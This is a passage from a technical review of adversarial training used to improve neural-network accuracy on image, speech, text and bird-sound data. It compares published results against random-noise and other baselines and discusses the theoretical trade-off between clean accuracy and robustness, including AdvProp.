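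Goodfellow and colleagues started from an existing maxout design that already used dropout and had an error of 0.94%. Training on FGS examples reduced this to 0.84%. They then made two changes, the first of which was to enlarge the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. With ordinary training, the larger network overfitted slightly and its error rose to 1.14%, so the extra units reduced the error only in combination with adversarial training.

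The second change concerned early stopping, which holds back part of the training data as a validation set and ends training when the error on that set stops falling. Here, training ended after 100 epochs without improvement. Under adversarial training, the validation error levelled off and gave little guidance about when to stop. The error on FGS versions of the validation images was still changing, so it was used instead to choose the number of epochs. The model was then retrained on all 60,000 images. Four runs with different random seeds had a test error of 0.77%, and a fifth had 0.83%.

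The difference of 36 digits overstates the benefit, because the large network is a poor choice for ordinary training. The best network with ordinary training had an error of 0.94%, and the best with adversarial training had 0.782%, a difference of 16 digits. Goodfellow and colleagues described 0.782% as statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that other researchers had reached with pre-training and dropout.

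The error counts show which of these differences could be luck. When two networks classify the same digits, only the digits that exactly one of them gets wrong affect the difference. If the networks are equally good, each of those digits is equally likely to be either network's error, and the difference has a standard deviation equal to the square root of their number. That number can't exceed the two networks' combined errors. For 94 and 84 errors, the standard deviation is therefore at most 13, or about 9 if the networks share half of their errors, so a gain of ten digits is weak evidence of improvement. For 114 and 78 errors, the standard deviation is at most 14, so a gain of 36 is at least 2.6 standard deviations and probably real.

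### Borrowed baselines and a proper control

In Nøkland's main results, without dropout, test error fell from 1.60% to 0.95% with logistic units, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and from 1.40% to 0.78% with rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The 0.95% came from layers of 1,200 units. With 800 units, the size of the baseline network, the error was 1.00%.

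These are the largest gains in the table, but the baselines came from papers by Simard and colleagues (2003) and Wan and colleagues (2013). Nøkland trained for 150 epochs in mini-batches of ten with a constant learning rate, and any of these choices could have changed the error by itself. Running the same program with epsilon set to zero would have shown how much of the gain came from the noise, but the MNIST results include no such run. Nøkland also used the test set for the initial experiments and only later moved to a validation set. Still, adversarial training did well with all three kinds of unit and at all three widths tried. The smallest rectified linear network, with 400 units per layer, had an error of 0.83%, lower than the 0.95% that Srivastava and colleagues had reported for dropout with 8,192 units per layer.

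Miyato and colleagues ran the missing control, the comparison in which random noise gave about five sixths of the improvement from FGS. They trained every version with their own code, chose the noise size for each method on 10,000 validation digits, retrained on all 60,000, and averaged ten runs. A follow-up paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), gives the same averages with standard deviations:

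| Training | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.11% ± 0.06 |
| Random noise | 0.84% ± 0.03 |
| FGS | 0.79% ± 0.03 |
| One step along the gradient, fixed L2 norm | 0.71% ± 0.03 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.64% ± 0.05 |

FGS training lowers the error on MNIST, but it misclassifies only about five fewer of the 10,000 test digits than training with random noise. If the standard deviations describe the same ten runs, this difference is probably not due to the random seeds, but it is so small that it might not recur on another 10,000 digits. The other two adversarial methods have a clearer advantage over random noise, with 13 and 20 fewer errors. Of the three adversarial directions, the sign of the gradient, which FGS uses, was the least effective.

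Virtual adversarial training needs a different calculation because it doesn't use the label. It measures how far noise $r$ changes the model's output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence has its minimum, zero, when there is no noise, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. The program therefore computes the gradient at a tiny random displacement $\xi d$ and scales the result to length $\epsilon$:

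$$g = \nabla_r\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x + r)\big)\Big|_{r = \xi d}, \qquad r_{\text{vadv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$ close to $x$, for a matrix $H$. The gradient at $\xi d$ is then proportional to $Hd$, and multiplying by $H$ turns a random vector towards the direction in which the probabilities change fastest. Repeating this step would improve the estimate, but one step worked about as well as several in these experiments. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus the divergence between the clean and the noisy output.

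### Convolutional networks and CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Nøkland also trained the baselines, with five runs of each version. The results depend on the network and on how the images were prepared. Simple scaling adjusts only the mean and spread of the pixel values, while whitening also removes correlations between pixels.

| Network and preparation | Ordinary | Dropout | Adversarial | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
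| Fully connected, simple scaling | 40.57% | 39.51% | 38.87% | 39.00% |
| Convolutional, whitened | 14.50% | 12.97% | 13.62% | 12.55% |
| Convolutional, simple scaling | 15.65% | 15.95% | 17.09% | 16.00% |

Adversarial training lowered the fully connected network's error by 1.7 points. The convolutional network's error fell by 0.9 points on whitened images but rose by 1.4 points on unwhitened ones. The standard deviations across runs were at most 0.3 points for both the ordinary and adversarial versions, so random seeds don't explain the increase. Dropout also raised the error slightly on the unwhitened images, which suggests that the network needed little extra regularisation there. The noise may also have been too large. Nøkland gives a single epsilon of 0.01 for the convolutional network, although whitening changes the scale of the inputs. Tuning epsilon separately for the unwhitened images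 should at worst have matched ordinary training, because an epsilon close to zero adds almost no noise.

Shaham and colleagues raised the accuracy of a VGG convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 90.79% to 91.36%, or 57 more correct images, by training on FGS examples. They also tried noise limited in the L2 norm and noise limited in the L1 norm, which changes a single input value. Both helped a little less than FGS examples on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported one accuracy for each network, and the standard deviation from the earlier calculation could be as high as 42 images.

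Their baseline was also weaker than it needed to be, because they had switched off the code that mirrors half of the images in every batch. The public version of the network, which includes mirroring, has an accuracy of 92.45%, according to the title of the post that introduced it. If nothing else differed, mirroring raised accuracy about three times as much as FGS examples did, with almost no extra computation.

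*Virtual Adversarial Training* uses a stronger baseline, a large convolutional network with dropout that has a 6.67% error on CIFAR-10. Random noise reduced the error to 6.30% and virtual adversarial noise to 5.81%, with standard deviations below 0.1 points. Random noise accounts for less than half of the improvement on CIFAR-10, compared with more than half on MNIST. The comparison doesn't include FGS.

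### Noise inside the network

Szegedy and colleagues' finding about the higher layers received little attention at first, partly because training the layers in turn is impractical in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues also had poor results with FGS noise in hidden layers. Units with unbounded output came to produce values so large that noise of a fixed size was negligible.

A cheaper method comes from Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*. Their program stores the sign of the loss gradient at each layer when it processes a mini-batch, and adds a multiple of it to the same layer's values for the next mini-batch:

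$$x_l^{t} \;\leftarrow\; x_l^{t} + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_l J^{\,t-1}\big).$$

Ordinary training already computes the gradients, so the method needs no extra passes. The stored noise comes from different images, which usually have different labels, and it tends to push the current images towards those classes. Adding this noise to the input alone barely reduced a trained network's accuracy, but adding it to all layers reduced accuracy more than FGS did.

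On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every network they tried improved, averaged over five runs:

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, layerwise | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, layerwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG | 92.1% | 92.65% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.27% | 91.1% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 91.53% | 94.1% | 68.2% | 71.4% |

These baselines used mirrored images but no random cropping. WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network trained with both, has a published error of 4.00% on CIFAR-10, which layerwise training reduced to 3.62%. This gain is much smaller than ResNet-56's, as one would expect from a stronger baseline, but on CIFAR-100 the error still fell by about two points, from 19.25% to 17.1%. On ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.2%.

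Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa also compared their method directly with FGS on a VGG network, using CIFAR-10 without any mirroring, cropping or dropout:

| Training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGS, epsilon 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.4% | 34.7% |
| FGS on the input | 88.7% | 77.1% |
| FGS in hidden layers | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Stored gradients in hidden layers | 91.2% | 68.4% |
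| Stored gradients, half of the loss from clean values | 91.5% | 64.8% |

Ordinary FGS training slightly lowered clean accuracy, even though this network had almost no other regularisation and should have had the most to gain. Among the four networks trained with noise, the higher a network's clean accuracy, the lower its resistance to FGS. In the random-noise experiments, too, lower test error did not accompany higher resistance to FGS. But training with FGS on the input raised the accuracy of a small fully connected network on grey CIFAR-10 images from 39.5% to 40.5%, which fits Nøkland's contrast between the two kinds of network.

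The paper has no control with random noise in the hidden layers, so it is uncertain how much the adversarial direction helps. It does compare the method with dropout, which is one kind of such noise. On CIFAR-100, dropout raised the VGG network's accuracy from 69.8% to 70.5%, layerwise noise raised it to 72.3%, and the two together raised it to 73.1%.

### Speech recognition

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) tested FGS adversarial training on Aurora-4, a set of read sentences with artificial noise and two kinds of microphone. They trained a convolutional network on 7,138 sentences, some clean and some noisy. After each mini-batch, they added FGS noise to its acoustic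 features, which describe the energy of the sound in 40 frequency bands, and trained on the altered batch as well. They chose an epsilon of 0.3 using separate development sentences.

| Test recordings | Sentences | Ordinary training | With FGS examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 330 | 3.21% | 3.51% |
| Noisy | 1,980 | 6.08% | 5.84% |
| Changed microphone | 330 | 6.41% | 5.79% |
| Noisy, changed microphone | 1,980 | 18.11% | 14.75% |
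| All | 4,620 | 11.05% | 9.49% |

More than 90% of the overall improvement came from the hardest recordings, which combine noise with a changed microphone. The word error rate rose on clean speech. The method also helped on CHiME-4, a set of tablet recordings from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas. With an epsilon of 0.1, it lowered the word error rate on real recordings from 30.55% to 28.82%, with reductions in all four places.

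Sun and colleagues also ran a random-noise control on Aurora-4, in combination with teacher–student training, in which a teacher network processes the clean version of each sentence and a student network learns to give the same output for the noisy version. Teacher–student training alone brought the word error rate to 9.70%. Adding noise with random signs reduced it to 9.48%, and FGS noise of the same size reduced it to 8.50%. The two kinds of noise were tested with the same amount of altered data, so the direction of the noise mattered far more here than on MNIST. The paper gives only one figure for each version, so the variation between runs is unknown.

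Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) reported in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* that test error fell from 18.3% to 16.5% with adversarial training on TEDlium v2, which contains more than 200 hours of recorded talks. They used very little adversarial noise. They added it only in the second half of the ten epochs, gave each mini-batch a 5% chance of getting an adversarial copy, and drew epsilon at random between 0 and 0.3. To avoid label leaking, they computed the noise from the model's own transcript instead of the correct one.

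They compared their adversarially trained model, which had 14 million parameters, with a published model that had 50 million. A smaller network can do better on a dataset of this size for reasons unrelated to adversarial training, and they did not report the small network's error after ordinary training. Adversarial training may have lowered the error, but this comparison can't be used to estimate by how much.

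### Text

Adding a small number to every pixel makes sense, but a word can't change by a small amount. In Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, the noise instead goes into the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. It follows the gradient itself, with a fixed L2 norm over the whole text, so this is a close relative of FGS:

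$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_s J}{\|\nabla_s J\|_2},$$

where $s$ is the sequence of embeddings. A network could make this noise harmless by learning very large embeddings, so the program rescales them to a mean of zero and a variance of one. An altered embedding no longer corresponds to any real word, and an attacker could not normally supply one. They therefore proposed the method purely as a regulariser, and gave up any claim to a defence.

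Their model was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. They first trained it to predict the next word, then to classify whole texts. The baseline was pretrained the same way and used dropout on the embeddings, with the rate tuned on validation data.

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Test texts | Baseline error | Adversarial error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, film reviews | 25,000 | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% |
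| Elec, product reviews | 24,792 | 24,897 | 6.24% | 5.61% |
| RCV1, news topics | 15,564 | 49,838 | 7.40% | 7.12% |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia topics | 560,000 | 70,000 | 0.90% | 0.79% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, short reviews | 9,596 | 1,066 | 17.9% | 16.8% |

The error fell on all five datasets. On IMDB, the model with adversarial training misclassified about 295 fewer reviews, a difference five times the largest standard deviation expected by chance under the earlier calculation. Random noise in the embeddings reduced the IMDB error only to 7.20%, about a sixth of the reduction from adversarial training. On DBpedia, random noise reduced the error to 0.85%, almost half of the reduction from adversarial training.

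Adversarial training changed the word embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" because the two appear in similar sentences. After training, it was the nineteenth-nearest. Noise that pushes "good" towards "bad" sharply raises a review classifier's loss, so training on such noise drives the two words apart.

Virtual adversarial training lowered the error further on four of the datasets, reaching 5.91% on IMDB, where it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the smoothness term, computed on millions of unlabelled reviews, had outweighed the loss from a few thousand short labelled ones.

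### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on adversarial training mostly tries to limit the loss of clean accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks with a noise level chosen at random for each example, and one of the levels is zero. Doubling the weight given to clean examples raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08% to 92.77%, and that of a larger WideResNet from 94.19% to 94.56%. If adversarial images were regularising these networks, a larger share of clean images should have lowered clean accuracy or made no difference. However, the comparison doesn't include a fully clean run, so it doesn't show whether a small share of adversarial images would still help.

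Adversarial training had a more favourable result on recordings of birds. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings that usually feature one clearly audible bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, where species overlap and the background is noisy. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every recording that contains a species above every recording that doesn't.

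Compared with ordinary training using the same data, augmentation and optimiser, adversarial training raised the mean score across seven test sites from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned examples. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came at a particularly noisy site, and there was almost none at a site where the score was already 0.68. Similarly, on Aurora-4, FGS examples helped most on the hardest recordings.

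FGS was only one part of the method. The loss penalised differences between the outputs for clean and altered sounds, as in TRADES, and the program also perturbed the network's weights in a harmful direction. Without a run that perturbs only the weights, or one that uses random noise, we can't tell how much FGS contributed.

Heinrich and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps most when the test data differ strongly from the training data. They estimated this difference for each site and calculated its rank correlation with the gain from adversarial training. The correlation was 0.43 for noise that raises the classification loss and 0.75 for a variant that disturbs the network's internal representation. Neither reaches the roughly 0.79 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with seven sites, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

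All the networks lost nearly all of their performance under ten-step PGD on the classification loss at an epsilon of 0.05, half the epsilon used in training. Adversarial training can evidently improve a model's scores on ordinary data without making it robust to strong attacks at that noise level.

### How much small datasets, weak baselines and tuning explain

Miyato and colleagues found that virtual adversarial training lowered test error on MNIST much more when fewer digits were labelled. With 100 labels, the error fell from 21.98% to 2.33%. It fell from 7.25% to 1.36% with 1,000 labels, from 4.32% to 1.25% with 3,000, and from 1.11% to 0.64% with all 60,000. Part of the gain with few labels came from the unlabelled digits, which only the virtual method could use.

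The advantage of adversarial noise over random noise also shrinks as the number of labels grows. *Virtual Adversarial Training* compares the two, using the unlabelled digits in both cases. With 100 labels, the test error was 1.36% for adversarial noise and 6.81% for random noise. With 1,000 labels, the errors were 1.27% and 1.58%, a gap smaller than the variation between the random-noise runs.

But adversarial training can also lower test error on large datasets. It reduced the error on DBpedia, which has 560,000 labelled texts, by 12% of its baseline value, whereas it reduced the error on RCV1, which has fewer than 16,000, by only 4%. The benefit probably depends on how much the model still overfits, which is affected by the network and the difficulty of the task as well as the number of examples.

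Weak baselines explain a good part of the early image results. In Nøkland's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training reduced the error of the fully connected network by 1.70 points without dropout and by 0.51 points with it. For the convolutional network on whitened images, the gains were 0.88 and 0.42 points. Dropout had therefore already provided at least half of the benefit of adversarial training. The text and CIFAR-10 results for the L2 and virtual methods are more convincing because their baselines included dropout and the gains still greatly exceeded chance variation.

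Tuning alone could have produced the smallest gains. Suppose an experimenter tries ten equally good settings on the MNIST test set, and their scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of five digits. The best of the ten will look about eight digits better than the average. This could account for most of a ten-digit improvement, the size of Goodfellow and colleagues' first result, but they didn't choose settings this way. They used their first guess for the weight of the adversarial loss and a validation set for early stopping. The effect is also far too small to explain Nøkland's gains of 48 to 62 digits, where the borrowed baselines are a greater concern than tuning.

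## When does it raise the test error instead?

On large image datasets, adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. It lowered the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network by almost a percentage point, and all four of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' networks made more errors on clean images after fine-tuning on FGS images. This seems odd because adversarial training makes training data harder to memorise, and regularisation is supposed to help on unseen data. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up the claim that adversarial training narrows the generalisation gap with the claim that it lowers the test error.

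### The gap and the error

By definition,

$$\text{test error} = \text{training error} + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

A regulariser narrows the gap between training and test error by making the training data harder to fit, which usually raises the training error. The test error falls only if the gap shrinks by more than the training error grows. In the extreme case, a network gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label and misclassifies 90% of both the training and test images, so its gap is zero.

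Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with ten-step PGD, at epsilons of up to 16 brightness levels. On all three datasets, a larger epsilon narrowed the gap between training loss and test loss but raised the clean test error.

They repeated the CIFAR experiments with FGS in place of PGD:

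| Images | Epsilon | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss | Gap in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 89.32% | 0.038 | 0.467 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 86.67% | 0.086 | 0.495 | 0.409 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 82.83% | 0.252 | 0.637 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 62.01% | 0.469 | 1.776 | 1.307 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 59.78% | 0.656 | 1.723 | 1.067 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 56.30% | 0.822 | 1.797 | 0.975 |

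On CIFAR-10, increasing epsilon from the smallest value to the largest narrowed the gap between training and test loss by 0.044 but raised the training loss by 0.214, so the test loss rose. On CIFAR-100, increasing epsilon from 4/255 to 8/255 narrowed the gap by more than it raised the training loss, so the test loss fell slightly, but accuracy still dropped by 2.2 points.

These figures compare weaker with stronger adversarial training and include no network trained without it. Single-step training can also collapse at the larger epsilons, which would change clean accuracy for a different reason. The PGD runs are therefore better evidence for the general pattern.

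Loss and error can move in opposite directions because the loss also depends on confidence. Suppose a network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on nine of ten images and 0.001 on the tenth, which it misclassifies. Its average loss is 0.70. A less confident network gives the right label a probability of 0.8 on eight images and 0.3 on the two it misclassifies. Its average loss is 0.42, although it makes twice as many errors.

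Wen and colleagues found that adversarial training pushes networks towards this cautious behaviour. For each image, they subtracted the highest other score from the correct label's score, which gives a positive number when the network is right. As epsilon rose, these differences clustered around zero. The network became less confident both when it was right and when it was wrong, and more test images ended up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary.

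They traced this to the weights. In most layers, training at a larger epsilon made the singular values more alike. Singular values measure how much a layer stretches its input in different directions. The layers then smoothed out differences in all directions, including those that separate one class from another. The networks did become less sensitive to noise. On CIFAR-10, noise limited to 4/255 changed the loss by 0.134 on average in a network trained at 4/255, and by 0.089 in one trained at 16/255.

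Whether the gap narrows also depends on how it is measured. On CIFAR-10, the gap in loss narrowed but the gap in error rate widened, because the networks had enough capacity to classify nearly all the training images correctly, though only by a small margin. When Wen and colleagues restricted the networks' capacity by capping the largest singular value of each layer, the gap in error rate also shrank as epsilon increased.

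### Many weak clues or one strong one

The loss of accuracy could be a fault of the training method, or it could be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple classification problem in which it is unavoidable.

Each input has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

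When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of this average gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. Ordinary training can therefore reach a lower error by using the weak features.

An attacker with an epsilon of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by $-0.06y$. Their average then has a mean of $-0.03y$, and a classifier that relies on it is right only 0.1% of the time. This classifier is linear, so FGS finds exactly this noise. The noise energy is 36, compared with about 10,000 for the input. Flipping the strong feature would take a change of more than 1.

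A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid the problem. Suppose its clean accuracy is 99%. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of those. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these cases, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak features the other. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, but they now point to the wrong class, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

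In general, a classifier with a clean error of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%, while one with 95% clean accuracy can reach 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for a linear support vector machine, adversarial training finds the second solution, which uses only the strong feature. This lowers clean accuracy by more than four points, and no amount of extra data would recover the loss.

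They saw something similar in a linear classifier that separates 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that are only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but easier to fool.

Among networks without adversarial training, the more accurate ones also tend to be easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and fits a formula relating their accuracy to the maximum-norm noise needed to fool them. By that formula, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes about a third as much noise as fooling one with 60%. This is a correlation across different designs, so it doesn't show that making a given network more robust must lower its accuracy.

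### Do real images force the choice?

Wen and colleagues doubted that the proof by Tsipras and colleagues applies to neural networks. But the proof's upper bound on robust accuracy holds for every classifier, so any doubt has to be about whether real data fit its assumptions. The proof assumes that the only robust clue is imperfect, and that accuracy beyond 95% has to come from clues that a small amount of noise can reverse.

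People seem to be a counterexample, since they classify photographs accurately and ignore small noise. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile clues that people overlook. They add that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on fragile clues and lose accuracy without them.

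*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes a more direct objection, that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If any two images from different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart in the maximum norm, a classifier can give every point the label of its nearest image. Noise of size $\epsilon$ leaves an image within $\epsilon$ of its starting point and more than $\epsilon$ from every image of another class, so its label stays correct. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from training methods that fail to find such a classifier or from poor performance on new images.

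Researchers can measure distances only between the images they have, but this argument requires the separation to hold for all the images that the classes can produce. In the numerical example above, two inputs with different labels almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, even in a sample as large as CIFAR-10. That is more than 30 times $2\epsilon$, yet no classifier for that problem can combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy. Full separation is plausible for photographs of frogs and trucks, but distances within a dataset don't prove it.

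Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, took a more general approach, with no particular data distribution and no limit on the amount of data. For classification, the result is that

$$\text{clean error} + \text{robust error} \ge \text{share of inputs within } \epsilon \text{ of a decision boundary},$$

where robust error is the error under the best possible attack. The reasoning is that an attacker who can cross the boundary has a choice of two labels, at least one of which is wrong. In fact, this means that the robust error alone is at least as large as the share of inputs near a boundary. The sum is also at least the probability that two independent labels for the same input would disagree, so ambiguous images set a limit of their own.

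For regression, the corresponding bound uses the largest change in the prediction that the noise can cause. With half the squared error as the loss, the clean and adversarial losses add up to at least a sixth of the average squared change. For a linear model with weights $(3, -1)$, the noise can change the prediction by up to $4\epsilon$, so at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the two losses add up to at least 0.67. Bahmani worked through a family of polynomial models in which the problem gets worse as the degree rises.

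Robustness must reduce accuracy if every nearly optimal model changes sharply close to many inputs. The bound doesn't force this trade-off if some accurate model is smooth, and the separation argument amounts to a claim that such models exist for images. Bahmani also warns against generalising from problems with a simple solution, such as a linear one, and the example with weak features would be one of these problems.

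### Harmless noise and too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), argued that adversarial training can raise the test error even when a perfect and robust model exists. They attributed this to a shortage of data. A model with more weights than training examples can fit the examples in many ways, and extra examples can steer it towards a worse fit even if their labels are correct.

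A linear model with three inputs is enough to show this. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1$ and the only training example is $(1, 1, 1)$, with label 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm, which is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. If we add copies of the example in which only the second input changes, the label stays the same because the true rule ignores that input. Fitting all the copies exactly then requires the second weight to be zero, and the smallest exact fit becomes $(1/2, 0, 1/2)$.

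The model is now perfectly robust to changes in the second input, but it has moved weight onto the third input, which is also irrelevant. Suppose the inputs in the test data are independent with a mean of zero, and the third has a variance of 10 while the others have a variance of 1. The mean squared error then rises from

$$\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{10}{9} = 1.67 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \tfrac{1}{4} + 0 + \tfrac{10}{4} = 2.75.$$

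With three independent training examples, the model would find the true rule with or without the extra copies, so the copies would do no harm. The argument depends on two assumptions, that training is biased toward a small norm and that this bias suits the test data badly. If the third input had a variance of 1, the same copies would have lowered the error. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses an ordinary model to label unlabelled data.

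Robust accuracy can also require more training data than clean accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose inputs form overlapping normal distributions in $d$ dimensions. With a suitable amount of overlap, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy at a fixed epsilon needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the learning method. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

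The type of data also matters. In a second problem, where every input value is either 1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 can be robust without the extra examples. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, which may be one reason robustness is so much easier to achieve on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network that fitted its training images completely even under PGD, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with 87% on clean images. The overfitting therefore mainly reduced accuracy under attack.

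Under the shortage explanation, the loss of clean accuracy should eventually shrink as the training set grows, whereas under the weak-feature explanation it should remain, because the conflict is in the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with PGD on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

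That trend fits the weak-feature explanation better, because a network needs a lot of data to learn which weak features are reliable. It doesn't rule out a shortage of data, since even the full datasets may be too small for the loss to start shrinking.

### AdvProp: separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that batch normalisation causes the rise in test error. Most image networks use this step, which subtracts the average of each internal value over a mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation. Adversarial images produce different internal values from clean ones, so the average of a mixed batch doesn't fit either group. For example, if a value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, its average over an evenly mixed batch is 1.

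Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shares all other weights between them. Each training step attacks the clean batch using the adversarial layers, adds the losses on the clean and adversarial batches, and updates the weights. At test time, the network drops the adversarial layers.

The attack was PGD. For the residual networks, it took five steps with an epsilon of 4 brightness levels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's validation images and the change from ordinary training.

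| Network | Ordinary training | Usual adversarial training | AdvProp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

Using separate statistics turned a loss in accuracy into a gain, with the same images, the same noise and almost the same network. The smallest gain, 0.4 points, is 200 of the 50,000 validation images. Chance differences between two equally good networks could have a standard deviation of up to about 150 images, so that gain alone would be weak evidence, but gains on all four networks are much harder to explain by chance.

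Xie and colleagues also tried several attack strengths on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks from the small B0 to the large B7. Their weakest attack, a single step with an epsilon of 1 level, is close to FGS.

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, one step, epsilon 1 | AdvProp, five steps, epsilon 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
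| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The single weak step gave most of the benefit on the large networks and, on the smallest, did better than the stronger attack. Clean accuracy can therefore improve without multi-step noise.

With five attack steps, AdvProp takes seven forward and backward passes per batch, five for the attack and one each for the clean and adversarial images, while ordinary training takes one. Shortening the training doesn't work, because AdvProp with five-step PGD reached only 66.8% accuracy in 15 epochs. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a single-step follow-up, reduces the computation needed to make and use the adversarial images, and keeps the separate normalisation layers.

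AdvProp refutes the idea that training on adversarial images must lower clean accuracy on a large dataset. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues that one classifier can't be both highly accurate and robust on their data. An AdvProp network is in effect two classifiers that share most of their weights, and the one used at test time has normalisation layers that never processed adversarial images during training.

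The other classifier, which uses the adversarial layers, was less accurate on clean images than the same network after ordinary training. Xie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 73.7% for B0 and 83.3% for B7. Part of that loss comes from using statistics meant for adversarial images, but a real conflict between accuracy and robustness would also lower accuracy on clean images.

It is also uncertain whether the noise has to be adversarial, because no experiment used separate normalisation layers for random noise. A third set of layers, for images that ordinary augmentation had rotated or otherwise distorted, raised B0's best accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%. Separate statistics evidently help with other kinds of altered images too.

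### What tips the balance

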